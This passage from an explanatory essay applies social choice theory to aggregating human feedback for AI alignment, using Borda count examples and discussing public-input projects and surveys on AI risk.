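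Even so, not every vote on AI will produce a cycle. If everyone sees halt, slow and fast as points on a line and likes options less the further they are from their favourite, no cycle can arise with an odd number of voters, and the median voter's favourite wins. In the example, the cycle would disappear if Chloe ranked slow above fast, and slow would win. But the theorem does mean that someone has to choose which of its conditions to give up.

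*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, applies social choice theory to the training of AI models. Companies that train on human ratings already combine people's judgements, usually without treating this as a voting problem. Conitzer and colleagues argue that companies should decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it, and should use the theory's findings on each method's faults.

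One of those faults is that adding a near-copy of an option can change the winner. Suppose three people prefer fast to slow and two prefer slow to fast. Under the Borda count, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so fast wins by 3 to 2. Now add "slightly slower", which everyone ranks just below slow. Fast gets 6 points and slow gets 7, so slow wins, although nobody has changed their mind about fast and slow. This matters for AI because models easily generate many similar answers, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues found that standard training on preferences implicitly works like a Borda count.

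Asking for numbers instead of rankings avoids Arrow's theorem but rewards exaggeration. In the earlier example, three people judged a serious failure to be as bad as losing 3, 10 and 80 training runs. If the third person says 800, the average rises from 31 to 271, high enough to rule out all three changes to the training run. The median stays at 10, so it is harder to manipulate, but it also ignores how strongly the third person feels, even if 800 is their honest answer.

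### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an early test of public input called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the results into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own in their ideas, and used them to train a small model. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well in language and mathematics. Public input therefore need not make a model worse, but the researchers still chose the question, the voting method and how to use the statements in training.

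In August 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of its rules for model behaviour with the views of over 1,000 people from around the world. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes, left some for later and declined others. The participants influenced the rules, but OpenAI decided which changes to make.

A larger 2025 study, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Collecting more ratings would not have captured this variety, because people could again choose only among the candidate answers they were given, which were too similar to reflect their differences.

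All three projects asked people how a model should talk or behave, and none asked them to set a risk limit for self-improving AI. A company would give up much more by handing over that decision.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of 5,410 American adults worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far. So did 56% of about 1,000 AI experts, so lack of expertise alone doesn't explain the public's concern. Gallup found the same year that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

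The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute has an interest in such results, but they are broadly consistent with Pew's and Gallup's.

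These answers favour caution but don't show how much risk people would accept. Taken literally, "proven safe" means zero risk, which testing cannot establish. Someone who gives that answer might still accept a small risk for a cure for cancer, or might refuse any risk of extinction whatever the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about such trade-offs directly, much as Fischhoff and Slovic did in 1978. They would also have to include people outside the United States, who would bear most of the risk of a global disaster.
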